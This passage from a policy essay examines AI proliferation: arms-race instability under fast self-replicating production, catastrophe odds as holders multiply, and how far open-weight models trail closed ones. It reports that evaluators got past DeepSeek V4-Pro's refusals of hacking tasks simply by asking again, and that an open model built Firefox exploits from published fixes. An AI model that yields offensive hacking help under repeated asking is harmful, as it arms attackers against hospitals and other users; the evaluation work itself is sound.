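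The pact also differs greatly from giving the technology to everyone, because it works by keeping the two sides unequal. The laggard has to accept that its rival will reach transformative AI first. In the example above, a leader that shared enough to bring the laggard within one discovery would restart the race. Nobody knows how many months of lead in AI would correspond to a gap of two discoveries, so the United States can't use the model to decide how much to share with China.

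### Equals who can rearm overnight

Both models stop once somebody succeeds. People who expect equals to deter one another after that are mostly generalising from nuclear weapons. Once each side can destroy the other, extra warheads make little difference, and neither can expect to win by striking first.

Gubrud (1997) argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that molecular manufacturing would remove both of these restraints. A machine that copies itself in 15 minutes could double a country's production every 15 minutes. A rival that started an hour late would be four doublings behind, and so outnumbered 16 to 1. Gubrud thought that an advantage of only a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. Both sides would soon run out of materials or energy, perhaps within a day, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly or lose it.

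Forces that had stopped growing could still be unstable. Gubrud expected huge numbers of small weapons to mix in the oceans and in orbit, where neither side had a border to defend. The more of them there were, the closer each would be to its nearest enemy, and the less time an attack would take. A side that attacked everywhere at once could destroy much of the other's force before a warning spread. Missile submarines, which helped keep the Cold War stable because they were hard to find, would no longer be able to hide.

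He expected nuclear deterrence to survive at first, though deep shelters and cheap interceptors could gradually weaken it. A country that felt threatened might respond by building hundreds of thousands of warheads. But he admitted that large nuclear arsenals ought to be enough to deter an attack, and doubted only that commanders would stay calm enough for this to work.

Gubrud thought that advanced AI could create the same danger without molecular machines. People limit how fast a country can arm because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. If AI replaced them in mines, factories and military headquarters, production could expand without these limits. A fully automated industry could in principle build more of itself, though more slowly than molecular machines could.

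His argument is much stronger if forces double quickly than if they double slowly. Suppose a country takes a week to notice that its rival has begun to build up its forces. If those forces double every day, the rival has a 128-to-1 advantage by then. If they double every six months, as computing power does in Gan's model of a pause, the advantage is less than 3%. Robot factories would need ore, power stations and transport, so they would probably be closer to the slow case at first. Copies of an AI system could multiply much faster, but only until they filled the available chips.

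Equality between rivals could therefore be stable while weapons take years to build but become unstable once they take days. Gubrud thought that even equals would need arms control. He proposed letting other countries monitor the facilities that mass production would need, and arranging this before a confrontation began.

Treder also warned that countries that could make everything they needed at home would trade less, and would lose one of their reasons to keep the peace. He expected the technology to reach rival groups within countries, which could lead to coups and civil wars, and to reach terrorists.

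### From ten holders to ten thousand

Deterrence works best on governments, which have territory and people to lose. Waltz's case for a gradual spread of nuclear weapons was about states, and it doesn't apply to an attacker whom nobody can identify or who expects to die.

The earlier calculation about nuclear states assumed that each holder independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, which is an invented figure. With *N* holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.999^*N*.

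| Holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Each of the ten thousand holders would have to be a thousand times safer, with a yearly risk of about one in a million, to bring their combined yearly risk back down to 1%. Fear of retaliation could hardly make ten thousand companies, groups and individuals that much safer.

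In practice, the holders' risks would not be independent. If all ten thousand ran copies of the same AI system, and the only danger were one hidden flaw in it, the yearly chance of a disaster would stay at 0.1%, but every copy might fail at once. One holder's disaster could also frighten the others into taking more care, or start a war that drew them in.

Their risks would not be equal either. If 100 of the ten thousand each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the others had none, the average would still be 0.1%, and a catastrophe would be just as close to certain. But it would then be worth finding those 100 and keeping the technology from them. A company that runs its own model can at least try to do this by checking its customers, but it can't once it has published the weights.

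Defences spread along with the technology. With the original numbers, ten thousand holders would cause about ten catastrophes a year, and defenders would have to prevent 99.9% of them to reduce the rate to one a century. Whether they could do so depends on the kind of harm. A software fix can protect everyone who installs it, whereas a vaccine takes time to make and distribute.

In computer security, the evidence from 2026 points both ways. In July, Hugging Face defended itself using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the view of Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

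A published fix can also help an attacker. Firefox's developers publish changes to the browser's code before users receive the update. In a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had found the flaws first, but users were still exposed until the update arrived.

### How far open-weight models trail

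How many people hold a powerful AI model depends largely on how soon someone publishes the weights of an equally good one. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that since January the best open model had trailed the best closed model by about four months on average, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

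The four-month figure is generous to open models. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

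*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures hacking skills separately. It reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. The second comparison is weaker evidence because it uses fewer tests.

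| Ability and period | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| General, January 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| General, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a steady trend. The lag in hacking seemed to shrink between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's October figure is longer, but it comes from different tests, so it may not mean the lag has grown again. AISI also warned that its result might not hold for the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026. British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had overtaken GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models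 at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused the hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times. Cost is not much of a barrier either. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with the older closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The largest open models need expensive hardware, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

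### Whether distribution is a choice

A single company that keeps its weights private mostly delays distribution. If the recent pattern holds, the abilities it sells will be free to download, without the company's rules, about four to eight months later. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. This helps only if companies give defenders access and defenders act on what they find.

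The lag is this short because a few developers, most of them Chinese, can train models close to the frontier and choose to publish them. If they all stopped publishing, the lag would grow by a month every month. The governments that could restrict these developers can therefore still choose whether to allow distribution, though only for future models. The Chinese government's choice probably matters most.

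So far, open weights also haven't given rival states the equality that is supposed to deter them. Closed models keep learning to do more valuable tasks, which leaves open ones in "a state of perpetual catch-up", according to the newsletter Interconnects. A government that fears a rival's newest system gets little reassurance from a model that is six months older. But open weights do give more people access to the technology, and an older model may be enough for someone who wants to attack a hospital.
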